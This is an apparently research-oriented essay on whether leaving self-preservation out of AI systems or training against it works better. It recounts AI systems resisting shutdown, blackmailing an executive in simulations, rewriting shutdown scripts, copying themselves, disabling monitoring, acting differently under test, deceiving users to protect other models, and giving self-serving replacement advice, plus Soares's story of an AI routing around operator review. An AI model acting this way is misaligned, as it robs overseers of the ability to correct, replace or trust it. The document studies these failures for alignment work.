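In Yudkowsky's example, an AI has the goal of making people happy. At first it organises files and tells jokes. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin, so the programmers penalise that, and it turns to cocaine. They penalise every prohibited drug, and it plans research into a new one. They penalise all forcible drugging by the AI, and it plans to build a machine to do it, then to pay people to do it, then to advertise heroin. After one more penalty, it goes back to harmless tasks, such as helping landladies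 with the garbage. Later, when it is too capable for anyone to edit, it finds that it can alter people's brains to produce their own opiates. Each penalty dealt only with the options the AI could think of at the time, so its good behaviour afterwards was weak evidence about what it would do next.

In the earlier shutdown calculation, complying was worth 60 to the warehouse robot and resisting was worth 85. Suppose the robot has eleven ways to resist, worth between 75 and 85. Banning the best one may lower the value of resisting by only one point, and it leaves ten others. The robot complies only when the designers have found and banned all eleven. If they instead make compliance worth more than 85, the robot will prefer it to every method of resisting, including those the designers never thought of, though setting the value too high would give the robot a reason to switch itself off.

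The argument requires a system that searches for options, a setting too complicated for designers to list everything similar to X, and values that they can't define exactly. A ban on the centre square in tic-tac-toe works because anyone can check that no other square serves the same purpose. Chess is far more complicated, but programmers can define a win exactly, so they don't need to list every bad move.

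Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko is a real example. It designed fleets for a naval wargame whose rules required players to hold some ships back as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships as tenders and swapped them with damaged ships at the front. The tournament directors changed the rules to slow down the swap, but Lenat reported that the changes created more loopholes than they closed. In one, a damaged ship sank itself so that it wouldn't reduce the fleet's agility.

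A commenter on the Arbital page objected that reasonable people won't build a system that maximises something subject to a list of ad hoc penalties, because the design is obviously doomed. Yudkowsky replied that he expected the commenter's preferred design to end up maximising over a rich set of options too. Arbital recommends listing what a system may do instead of what it may not. The warehouse grammar lists the permitted goals but doesn't restrict the robot's plans. The lever on rack 12 also showed that even a permitted goal can protect the robot.

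### Learning what a ban is for

Stuart Armstrong asked whether a system could learn what a ban was for. In his example, a cleaning robot rushes its work and breaks a white vase. Its designers forbid it to break white vases, then it breaks a blue one, and they keep adding bans one colour at a time. A better robot would treat the bans as examples and infer that it shouldn't break any vases. The robot needs some ability to generalise anyway, since even the ban on white vases has to apply in every room and every kind of light.

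Image-recognition networks offer some hope, because they often handle new examples well. A network that favours simple rules may learn "don't break vases" more easily than a list of colours. But a simple rule can also be the wrong one. If people give rewards by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" may be simpler than any rule they intended. Armstrong hoped that systems could generalise much further, for example by inferring from quite different bans that imprisoning small children is wrong. He also asked whether a system could learn this way without simply learning to manipulate people.

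This solution is hard to combine with exclusion by architecture. A robot can infer that a set of bans protects the off switch only if it can represent the off switch. If designers remove that concept, the robot can no longer understand the bans.

### Deep deceptiveness

Soares (2023), in *Deep Deceptiveness*, makes a related argument about banning thoughts. He is criticising the plan of training an AI not to deceive people, but the argument also applies to representations that designers leave out. It has four premises:

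1. Whether deceiving its operators would serve a system's aims is a fact about the world.
2. A capable general problem-solver finds and exploits useful facts by combining methods that are harmless on their own.
3. A ban on deceptive thoughts stops the thoughts it recognises, but it changes neither the fact nor the general methods.
4. Designers cannot remove the general methods without crippling the system.

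According to this argument, a capable enough system will tend to get the benefits of deception by some route the ban doesn't cover, so designers could not prevent this by removing a single "deception" component.

Soares illustrates this with a story that he admits is fanciful. An AI is working towards something like a bacterium with a diamond-like shell, and it sends instructions to a laboratory that people run. Training has given it an internal mechanism that shuts down any thought leading towards deception. Long instructions cause delays because the operators review them. The AI can't think about the review, since that could lead to thoughts of evading it, and it doesn't remember the instructions they rejected. It knows only that delays grow faster than the length of its instructions, and it infers a more than 1 percent chance that its next batch will lock up the laboratory for 200 years.

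The AI tries to work out which instructions cause delays, but its reasoning stalls whenever the mechanism cuts off a thought. A monitoring process treats this as an ordinary fault and restates the problem as an abstract graph, a format the AI uses for strategy games and network routing. The operators become nodes, and numbers on the links represent how carefully each operator checks. A brute-force search finds a solution, which is to send a dozen or so small requests first and the long one on a particular weekday. The mechanism has never worked on graphs, so it doesn't react. The AI has avoided careful review without thinking about deceiving anyone. When it translates the solution back, it discovers that it cannot complete certain thoughts, and it begins to repair that too.

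Whether deception is useful to a system depends on the system's goals as well as on the world. In the shutdown calculation, for example, only the robot that valued its own survival resisted a replacement almost as good as itself. Soares accepts that designers could use this, and one of his two solutions is an AI whose goals deception really wouldn't serve. Such an AI could consider deceiving people without restriction and still decide against it. His other solution is to ensure that the AI never combines its methods in a way that reveals the benefits of deception. He thinks this requires a far deeper understanding of the AI's thinking than people expect.

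The premise about exploiting useful facts depends on ability, and weaker systems may never find the workaround. A robot that only plans routes on a fixed map is unlikely to restate its shutdown as a different problem. Soares agrees that weak systems may be easy to make non-deceptive, so he regards success with them as poor evidence about stronger ones. One reader pointed out that people constantly bend rules and tell small lies, yet human institutions often work well enough. Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center asked why the AI would find something as elaborate as a graph before a more mundane workaround. Soares conceded that this needed more explanation.

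A better ban might also recognise deception in more forms. The same reader imagined a classifier that translates each plan back and forth, examines it from several angles, and rejects any plan to get around the classifier. The AI could still find a workaround by accident, but it couldn't search for one. This is a good reply for systems whose plans the classifier can follow, but a weaker one for a system that keeps inventing new ways to represent problems, because those representations will be unfamiliar to the classifier. It also requires a detailed concept of deception somewhere in the system, so it abandons the attempt to exclude that concept.

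Removing the general methods would ruin a research AI but might not affect a warehouse robot much. The robot needs to search graphs to plan its routes, but it doesn't need to invent new formats for its problems.

The conclusion is also slightly stronger than the premises support. The premises show that a system could deceive people without a deception component, but a particular network may still have one, and removing it might prevent most of the deception the network is capable of at that stage. Only removal experiments can show whether it does. Deceptiveness can have more than one causal basis, and one of these, a strong general planner, is something designers usually want to keep.

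### Changing the aim

Deception can also arise without any thinking. *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* recounts how the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried in 2000 to limit how fast his simulated organisms replicated. After each mutation, his program tested the mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to pause in the test environment and speed up outside it. When Ofria made the test environment harder to recognise, they began to speed up at random, so some passed the test. A search for deceptive thoughts would have found nothing. Ofria eventually solved the problem by penalising fast replication directly in the main simulation, where he tracked replication along each line of descent and eliminated any organism that outpaced its ancestors.

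The post recommends specifying what an AI aims at instead of banning some of its thoughts. In the laboratory story, the AI could work out that its schedule evades review, but it never considers the question. If it aimed not to mislead its operators, it would have a reason to do so. It could then use the ingenuity it applies to designing bacteria to avoid accidental deception.

If this reply is right, most of Soares's argument still stands, and the difficulty becomes choosing and installing the right aim. The post concedes that this is probably very hard, because few possible systems have the right aims and keeping a system away from bad aims doesn't lead it to a good one. Punishing an AI for deceptive thoughts might produce only a reflex against them. If its aim is slightly wrong, it may resist correction. One commenter added that designers who could set an AI's aims this precisely wouldn't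 need to worry about deception separately.

### Fairness through unawareness

The same problem arises in lending. A bank that wants its lending model to treat two groups alike may delete group membership from the data, an approach known as fairness through unawareness. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) explains that this fails when the data still contain proxies for group membership ("redundant encodings"). For example, deleting the Facebook fields for a man's sex and the sex he is interested in almost certainly does not hide that he is gay, because an informal study could predict this from the preferences of his male friends. Redlining, the practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods because of who lives there, is a much older example of discrimination by proxy.

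Suppose 500 people from group A and 500 from group B apply for loans, and both groups are equally likely to repay. In the past, biased loan officers approved 80 percent of applicants from A and 40 percent from B, wherever they lived. A model learns to approve people at the rates in these records. The bank deletes group membership from the records, but 90 percent of A live in the north of the city and 90 percent of B in the south.

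In the north, the officers approved 360 of the 450 people from group A and 20 of the 50 from group B, which is 380 out of 500, or 76 percent. In the south, they approved 40 people from A and 180 from B, which is 220 out of 500, or 44 percent. The model therefore approves 0.9 × 76 + 0.1 × 44 = 72.8 percent of group A and 0.1 × 76 + 0.9 × 44 = 47.2 percent of group B. The gap widens again if the bank adds a second variable, such as each applicant's usual supermarket, that splits the groups as sharply as address does and is independent of it.

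| Information the model receives | Group A approved | Group B approved | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group membership | 80.0% | 40.0% | 40.0 |
| Neighbourhood | 72.8% | 47.2% | 25.6 |
| Neighbourhood and supermarket | 75.6% | 44.4% | 31.2 |
| None of these | 60.0% | 60.0% | 0.0 |

Deleting both proxies closes the gap completely, but a real bank would also lose any information they contain about an applicant's ability to repay. A bank with hundreds of variables may not know which ones to delete. Dwork and colleagues warn that users, advertising networks and advertisers may all be unaware that an encoding exists.

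The lending model's bias returns without the model seeking a workaround, because group membership influenced the past decisions, so anything that predicts membership helps predict the decisions. Deleting a variable therefore does little when the variable is useful for the training objective and other inputs predict it. The warehouse robot's running status meets both conditions, because it affects how many pallets the robot moves, and the battery voltage and wheel speed reveal it. However, the lending example shows only that information survives deletion. To resist shutdown, the robot must also use that information to choose actions that keep it running.

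The remedy that Dwork and colleagues propose depends on knowing which differences between people should matter. Somebody defines a distance d(x, y) between any two applicants, which is small if they are alike for the purpose of the loan. The model M gives each applicant a probability of approval, and it must satisfy

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D is the difference between the two probabilities. If applicants who differ only in their address are 0.05 apart, their chances of approval may differ by at most 5 points, so rates of 76 and 44 percent break the rule. It applies whatever variables the model uses, but finding a good distance is one of the hardest parts of the proposal.

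Goguen and Meseguer's non-interference similarly compares the robot's behaviour with and without news of a shutdown. With either method, the people checking the system need the sensitive concept even if the system lacks it.

### Aims that a network learns

A written restriction may also fail because part of the system learns an aim that nobody wrote. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the objective that training uses to select a network from any objective the network itself pursues. The paper calls a network a mesa-optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training mostly selects networks by their behaviour, so any inner objective that produces the right behaviour during training can survive.

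In one of their examples, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward there. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that learned to seek red things will skilfully navigate to those objects instead of the doors. They also imagine a cleaning robot whose goal is to collect as much dust as possible in its vacuum cleaner. It cleans floors well until it discovers that it can also vacuum up the soil in a potted plant.

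The warehouse robot could learn to value survival in the same way. Suppose that during training, managers switch off robots that fall behind. A robot that wants to keep running then works hard, and may behave the same as a robot that wants to move pallets. The designers' grammar cannot express a survival goal, and their objective gives survival no value, but neither determines the objective the network learns.

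Hubinger and colleagues suggest why this might happen more often in varied environments. Suppose training can spend a total effort P on N situations that each need a different policy. Producing a network that does an amount x of its own searching costs f(x), so the effort that reaches each situation is

(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Let P be 1,000 units, and suppose that producing a network that does 20 units of searching takes 500 of them. With 10 situations, each situation gets 100 units without the internal search and 50 + 20 = 70 with it, so training favours a network that doesn't search. With 100 situations, the figures are 10 and 5 + 20 = 25, so training favours a network that does. This is a toy model, but it gives some reason to think that a robot trained for one warehouse is less likely to develop an inner objective than one trained for every kind of building.

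Designers can also write the search procedure themselves and train the network only to predict reward. This reduces the network's need to search and gives the designers more control over the objective. But the training data still don't determine what the network will predict in unfamiliar situations. If the network has learned to predict reward for red things, the system will head for red things even if the search procedure is written perfectly.

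This argument is theoretical. It shows how a restricted design could fail, but not how often that would happen. Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the systems of the time did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers.

### Systems that can rewrite themselves

A capable system may also drop the restriction. Soares gives the example of an AI that decides it isn't clever enough for a task and writes another AI to do it. The first AI's ban on deceptive thoughts may not stop it from leaving the ban out of the new program, because leaving it out isn't itself a deceptive act.

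In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out when an agent would want to change itself. In one version of their model, every action combines a move in the world with a choice of the agent's next utility function. Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

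Suppose each later step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, so a constant reward of r per step is worth r / (1 − 0.9) = 10r. The agent earns 0.5 per step if it plays seriously. After the change it would no longer care about winning and would earn only 0.1. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent by how they evaluate the future:

| Agent | How it evaluates the future | Value without the change | Value with the change | Choice |
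|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have then | 5 | 10 | Changes itself |
| Ignorant | By its current utility function, assuming its behaviour stays the same | 5 | 5 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | By its current utility function, predicting how its behaviour will change | 5 | 1 | Stays as it is |

Omohundro argued that intelligent systems in general will protect their goals. A theorem about self-modification supports him for realistic agents, meaning agents that foresee the effects of changing themselves and judge those effects by their current goals. Under the theorem, such an agent makes only changes that leave its behaviour optimal by its original utility function. The theorem assumes that the agent knows exactly what each change will do, which a real system might not.

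A robot with no self in its world model is likely to be ignorant in this sense. It can't predict that overwriting a certain file will change how it behaves, so it might delete its own restrictions by accident.

Even a realistic agent protects only what its utility function values. Suppose the warehouse robot values nothing but pallets, moves 90 a day under Mao's ban on planning for its own existence, and would move 100 without the ban. If it can rewrite itself, it has a reason to remove the ban. It would keep the zero weight on survival, because a robot that cared about surviving would sometimes sacrifice pallets to do so. Everitt and colleagues describe a similar case. Designers often make learning agents take some actions just to explore, and a realistic agent may rewrite itself to stop exploring because exploration lowers its expected utility.

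Designers could therefore make a restriction more durable by writing it into the utility function. But a realistic agent protects its utility function even if the designers made a mistake in it, and will resist their attempts to correct it.

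## Training against self-preservation instead of leaving it out

The alternative to exclusion is to let a system learn what shutdown is and then train it to accept shutdown. The system keeps the concept of its own survival, and its developers try to influence how it uses that concept.

### The case for training

Developers build a large language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict how a text continues, using a vast collection of books, web pages and conversations. In post-training, developers adjust it to answer users as the developers intend. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out Anthropic researchers' view of what these stages produce. In one of its examples, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue this story well, a model has to keep track of what David wants.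 Pretraining therefore gives the model many characters, or personas, based on real people, fiction and earlier AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one persona, called the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished system behaves.

Nearly every character in the text used to train language models would rather stay alive. A designer who wanted a model with no concept of survival would have to throw out most fiction, history and medicine, and would end up with a much worse model.

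The concept of shutdown is also useful for safety. In *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, Chin (2026) points out that an agent that gives up at every setback is no good for long tasks, while an agent that treats human intervention as just another setback will resist correction. The warehouse robot should find a way round a fallen box but not round an electrician who has come to switch it off. To tell the difference in a building its designers have never seen, it needs some idea of what the electrician is doing. It needs the same idea to judge requests. If another program asks it to park where it would block access to a second robot's off switch, a robot that understands shutdown can recognise the purpose and refuse, but a robot without the concept cannot tell the request from an ordinary parking instruction.

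Knowledge of shutdown is as useful for resisting it as for accepting it, so the case for training depends on whether developers can reliably influence how a model uses that knowledge. Some evidence that they can comes from training that went wrong. When researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to simple programming tasks, the models also began to express a desire to harm people. Marks and colleagues argue that a malicious person might slip security holes into someone else's program, so the training makes the Assistant more like a malicious person. When the user in the training examples explicitly asks for insecure code, the same answers no longer suggest malice, and the model does not start expressing a desire to harm people. Similarly, praising a child for playing a bully in a school play teaches acting rather than bullying.

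Marks and colleagues cite a 2025 study of GPT-4o in which researchers found an internal feature that strongly controlled this kind of misbehaviour. The same feature was active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. This suggests that the training had strengthened a character the model had already learned.

On this account, the crudest training could backfire. If developers reward a model for saying that it doesn't mind being switched off, but everything else it has learned suggests that somebody in its position would mind, the model may learn that the Assistant is lying. Marks and colleagues make this argument about training models to deny that they have emotions or moral status, and it applies equally to shutdown. They would rather have the model learn that the Assistant is genuinely comfortable with its situation.

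Marks and colleagues name the Terminator and HAL 9000 as bad role models for AI and recommend adding better ones to the training data. They regard Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes the character the company wants the model to have, as partly an attempt to create a new role model, which post-training then brings out. They think the training data should illustrate comfort with being turned off or modified, among other traits, because it is rare in existing stories. Unlike exclusion, this approach requires more text about shutdown.

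It is unclear how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant persona explains. Programs that learned chess and Go purely by trial and error pursue goals skilfully without imitating anyone, so enough reinforcement learning might also give a language model goals that belong to no persona. Marks and colleagues did not find their account any less accurate during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training, but they think it could become much less useful in future. Better role models might do little about goals acquired this way.

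### Copied from text or worked out from goals

The choice between exclusion and training depends partly on where self-preserving behaviour comes from. Mao traces it to human text, arguing that models cannot yet derive instrumental goals for themselves. Chin thinks it results from giving a system a goal, tools and awareness of its situation, much as Omohundro predicted. Developers could reduce the behaviour by leaving some text out if Mao is right, but if Chin is right, it would return whenever shutdown threatened a capable model's goal.

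If a model copies self-preservation from human writing, the behaviour should vary with details irrelevant to the goal, such as the AI's name or how dramatic the threat sounds. If the model works out that shutdown would hinder its goal, the behaviour should vary with the goal and with how much shutdown would hinder it, and extra time to reason should not make the behaviour rarer. The reasons a model gives are weak evidence either way, because many characters in human writing say they must survive to finish their work, and a model can copy that explanation along with the behaviour.

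### Blackmail in a simulated company

In June 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* reported tests of 16 models from several developers. The researchers gave each model a harmless business goal at a fictional company, where it could send emails by itself and read sensitive information. They then either told the model that an updated version would replace it or changed the company's direction so that it conflicted with the model's goal. In at least some cases, models from every developer acted against the company when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve the goal.

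In the best-known scenario, which involved blackmail, the model read company emails showing that an executive planned to shut it down later that day and was having an affair. Mao cites a blackmail rate of 96 percent for Claude Opus 4. Chin reports that instructing models not to blackmail anyone or leak information reduced the behaviour but did not end it, and that Anthropic had not seen anything similar in real use.

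In a summary quoted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Anthropic attributes the behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning". This favours the view that models arrive at self-preservation by reasoning. So does the fact that some of them harmed the company over a conflict of goals even when they weren't facing replacement. A transcript in a later Anthropic study also closely follows Russell's coffee argument. The model had the goal of serving American interests, and it reasoned that it could no longer do so once the company had decommissioned it.

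In that later study, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) nevertheless attribute the misbehaviour mostly to text. They propose that the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it as an AI in such a story would. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in a related scenario, in which an AI could sabotage cancer research, and changed only the AI's name. The model misbehaved much more often under names other than Claude. Changing the name doesn't change the goal or the available actions, so a system that worked out its best action from those alone would behave the same under any name. But safety training may also explain the result, if it restrains the character called Claude more than other characters. In that case, the model could still be working out the misbehaviour from its goal and available actions.

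### Sabotaging a shutdown script

Palisade Research ran its shutdown trials in a much simpler setting. As Chin describes them, the models solved a series of math problems after a warning that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 disabled or rewrote the script in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 runs with one. Grok 4 interfered about 90 percent of the time even after Palisade strengthened the instruction.

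Schlatter et al. expanded the work to more than 100,000 trials and concluded that the models resisted in order to complete the task. That fits the explanation that models work out the behaviour from a goal, as does Google DeepMind's finding that Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped resisting when the prompt gave shutdown clear priority. However, the models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) than when it was in the user's message. Neither explanation fits this result well, so some of the resistance may come from how models weigh competing instructions.

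*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) also found that resistance varied with how strongly the prompt evoked self-preservation. Chin reports that models resisted more when the researchers told them they would never run again. The task alone does not explain the difference, because a shutdown leaves the current mathematics problems unfinished whether or not the model ever runs again. The model may be copying human reactions to death, or it may be treating future tasks as part of its goal.

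Palisade's researchers suggested that self-preserving behaviour might also come from training on mathematics and programming. Developers reward models for correct final answers, which may also teach the models to get around obstacles. A model could acquire this habit without reasoning about its own shutdown or copying stories about survival, so removing such stories from its training text would not prevent it.

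Tests of OpenAI's o1 by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, give clearer evidence that goals play a role. Chin reports that when o1 had a strongly worded goal and found messages about its developers' plan to replace it soon, it tried to copy itself in about 2 percent of tests. In other tests with a strongly worded goal, it tried to disable its monitoring about 5 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent without the strong wording. Apollo designed these tests to find out whether o1 could recognise such strategies, so the rates don't measure how often it would use them in ordinary work.

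### The same choice from two sides

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) used a test with no unfinished task. Each model was shown test scores for two AI systems, one that a company was using and one that might replace it, and was asked whether the company should switch. The replacement's average score was always higher, by up to 5 percentage points. Each model answered once as the current system and once as the replacement, with the same scores both times.

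Suppose the warehouse robot succeeds at 90 percent of its tasks and a new robot at 92. The old robot could reasonably recommend against switching, since retraining the staff might cost more than the improvement is worth. That cost is the same whichever robot gives the advice, so if the model recommends keeping the old robot when it plays the old robot, and buying the new one when it plays the new one, its role has determined the answer. Migliarini and colleagues call the share of scenarios with this reversal the self-preservation rate. A model that answered at random would have a rate of 25 percent.

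Across 1,000 scenarios, 13 of the 23 models had rates above 40 percent. Rates ranged from 3.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 percent for Grok 4 Fast without extended reasoning, and GPT-5.2 had a rate of 61.3 percent. Reversals were most common when the replacement was less than 2 points better. In one transcript, the model wrote that the new system was better on all four tests, then planned to argue for staying by citing stability and integration costs, which were not in the prompt.

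To check whether the reversals came from the replacement overselling itself, Migliarini and colleagues asked the same models to judge the two systems as outsiders. The replacement's advice agreed with the outsider's more often than chance in every model they compared. The current system's advice agreed with the outsider's only weakly, or less often than chance in the most biased models, so most of the inconsistency came from the current system resisting replacement.

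They also added sentences to the prompt for two versions of the model Qwen3-30B, one of which reasons at length before it answers.

| Added to the prompt | Rate without extended reasoning | Rate with extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| You are honest, helpful and harmless | 77.4% | 35.3% |
| A competitor will also answer | 81.4% | 38.9% |
| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
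| Put the company's utility before your personal interests | 48.3% | 27.4% |
| Accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

The right-hand column is less reliable, because that version's rate varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 15 points. The left-hand column varied much less. Asking the model to put the company first lowered its rate by 28 points, although the prompt had given it no personal interests. It seems to have taken on the self-interest of an employee whose job is at risk.

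Migliarini and colleagues present their work as a test of instrumental convergence, but the results fit copying better. The current system has no task that only it can finish, and the better system would usually do more for the company's goals. Extra reasoning also weakened the bias, the opposite of what one would expect if models reasoned their way to it. In gpt-oss-20b, the rate fell from 69.8 percent at the lowest reasoning setting to 37.9 percent at the highest. However, more reasoning may also give a model more chance to recognise that it is being tested. The effect of calling the new model a fine-tuned version of the old one is also ambiguous. People feel better about a successor who resembles them, but a system that pursues only its goal also has less reason to resist a successor that probably shares that goal.

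The low rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests that training can reduce the bias, and Migliarini and colleagues credit Anthropic's safety training for it. But when they used the models' real names and published scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to let almost any competitor replace it, including some with worse scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, accepted its own successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in 89 percent of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27 percent. Claude's training may have replaced a preference for itself with a habit of agreeing to be replaced. A warehouse manager could easily switch off a robot with that habit, but she couldn't rely on its advice about whether to do so.

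The bias can matter for safety even when nobody is trying to shut down a dangerous system. In another version, the current system was known to produce malicious or vulnerable code more often than its equally capable replacement, yet Qwen3-30B without extended reasoning still had a rate of 78.4 percent. In a real company, such advice could keep insecure software in use.

### Protecting other models

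In a working paper that Fortune reported on in April 2026, researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz gave seven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, a task that would result in another AI model being shut down. All seven took steps to preserve the other model. These steps included deceiving users and disabling the shutdown.

The argument that survival serves most goals doesn't predict this, because the models' own operation was not at stake and they could complete the task only by letting the shutdown happen. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned from human writing to protect others, including strangers, or may have a broader aversion to harming other agents. Under either suggestion, it is more likely that the models copied the behaviour than that they worked it out by reasoning, although a model that has learned to avoid harm generally could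 also reason that shutting down another model counts as harm.

Zero-weighted self-valuation would not prevent this behaviour, because it concerns only the system's own survival. The warehouse robot could satisfy Mao's equation and still block the panel to protect the sorting machine next to it. Designers would also have to exclude the survival of every other machine, and then find another way to stop the robot from driving into them.

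### Changing the text a model learns from

Researchers can test the copying explanation more directly by changing a model's training text while keeping its goals and tools the same. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues (2026) that varied how often the pretraining data described AI systems behaving badly or well. The finished assistant behaved worse with more descriptions of bad behaviour and better with more descriptions of good behaviour.

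Kutasov and colleagues used the same idea to find out why Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail. They considered three explanations: the safety training had accidentally rewarded the behaviour, training for other skills had produced it, or the safety training had left a gap in which the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They concluded that the gap was mostly responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations with a user, whereas in the blackmail test the model used tools and acted alone.

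To change the model's expectations about AI systems, researchers generated fictional stories in which an AI behaves in line with Claude's constitution, and continued pretraining the model on them. Some of the stories showed an AI setting healthy boundaries or staying calm in difficult conversations, and narrated its thoughts. None of the stories targeted the test scenarios. Training on stories like these together with documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65 percent to 19 percent.

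The 46-point fall is strong evidence that expectations learned from text matter, but it doesn't prove that the original behaviour was copied. The stories give reasons as well as examples, so the model might still infer that blackmail would serve its goal and then reject it for the reasons given in them. The remaining 19 percent could come from copying or from reasoning about the goal.

Misbehaviour kept falling during later reinforcement learning, which is part of the case against the other two explanations. But that training used tasks designed to teach harmlessness, so it could not show whether rewarding correct answers in mathematics and programming teaches models to get round obstacles, as Palisade's researchers suspect.

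Training on examples that included the AI's reasons reduced misbehaviour more than training on its actions alone. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in situations very similar to the tests. Its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests fell only from 22 percent to 15 percent. They then had a model write new examples in which the AI also explained the values behind its decision, and training on these reduced the rate to about 3 percent. A larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1 percent.

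A set of ordinary conversations, about a twenty-eighth the size of the larger set, worked equally well. In these, a user faces an ethical dilemma, such as whether to bypass oversight to reach a reasonable goal, and the AI gives thoughtful advice. The AI itself is in no danger, so the conversations are not much like the tests. The model trained on them also did better on a broader assessment of misbehaviour.

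This is the best experimental support for keeping the concept. A model can't advise a user about evading oversight without understanding what oversight is for, so designers who removed that concept would also lose the most efficient training that Kutasov and colleagues found. In one transcript recorded after this training, the model considers blackmail, identifies it as coercion to preserve itself, and decides to comply with the shutdown. A model with no concept of its own preservation could not have rejected blackmail on those grounds. It might never have considered blackmail to save itself either, but it could still have considered it to save its goal.

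Training on scenarios like the dangerous ones generalised less well. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in very different situations, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received that training. Rewarding a system for passing a known test thus has a similar weakness to banning the actions designers have already thought of.

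None of this work establishes that leaving text out would be enough. Tice and colleagues' result suggests that a model might behave better if it read fewer stories about villainous AI, and developers could remove some of those with little effort. But a filter that removed every story about AI shutdown would also remove those in which an AI sets a good example by accepting it, and would leave in the human characters who fear death.

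Mao proposes training on text that expresses acceptance of one's own end. He fine-tuned a model on 500 synthetic examples, and all five of his measures of its language moved in the direction he had predicted. He expects a model with this attitude to show neither the resistance that Palisade found nor the bias that Migliarini and colleagues measured. But he did not test the model's behaviour, and a model can write calmly about its end and still act to prevent it.

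Chin doubts that any of these methods addresses the cause. He notes that recent Claude models score at or near zero on the original blackmail test, but that Anthropic has found other problems when its models work alone in high-stakes situations, including secretly tampering with code and helping a user commit fraud. He thinks a model that stops blackmailing people will defend its aim in another way. The examples don't prove this, since helping with fraud need not protect any aim of the model's own. Chin also recommends building shutdown mechanisms that don't depend on the agent's agreement, a precaution that works whichever explanation is right.

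Training may also mask the disposition without removing it. Kutasov and colleagues checked whether their models had merely memorised the constitution. Models that recalled it better also gave better answers to open questions and blackmailed less. But the models gave different answers about what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and this difference persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5.

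*Disentangling Self-Preservation in Language Models* reports more direct evidence of masking, from experiments on the internal activity of Google's Gemma-3-27B. Researchers can often link a tendency, such as refusing requests, to a direction in a network's activity, which is a pattern of numbers they can add or remove while the network runs. Removing the refusal direction made Gemma affirm self-preservation more often, so its post-training had apparently been suppressing those statements without removing whatever produced them. Adding a different direction, derived from responses to Zen koans, reduced blackmail in a shutdown scenario by 46 percentage points and lowered Gemma's score on a test of general knowledge by 2.4 points.

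## What removing a representation from a neural network does

The Gemma experiments edited a trained network while it ran. Designers who want a network without a certain concept can try the same thing on a larger scale, by finding whatever represents the concept and removing it. They can also train the network so that the representation never forms, or forms in a place they can delete. Intervening during training takes more resources than removing the representation afterward, but its effects have so far lasted longer.

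### Erasing a concept with LEACE

Each layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers, often thousands, for the next layer to use. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Concept erasure moves these points so that later layers can no longer extract a given concept from them.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derived the smallest edit that hides a concept from linear readers, which multiply each number by a fixed weight and add up the results. To compute the edit, researchers need a sample of the network's internal points, each with a label such as "shutdown due" or "no shutdown due". From the sample they estimate the average point, how the numbers vary together, and how each number varies with the label. The edit is

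r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ),

where x is a point and μ is the average point. W rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the part of the rescaled point that correlates with the label, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. The formula then subtracts this part from the original point.

Suppose one layer of the warehouse robot's network produces two numbers. The first is 3 + n when a shutdown is due and 1 + n otherwise, and the two cases are equally common. The second is always 5 + n. Here n depends on the weight of the pallet, averages zero and is unrelated to shutdown. A crude edit would replace the first number with its average, 2, which removes the information about shutdown but also removes one of the two copies of n. LEACE changes the first number to 2 + n, which removes only the information about shutdown. If n has a variance of 1, the average squared change is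 2 with the crude edit and 1 with LEACE.

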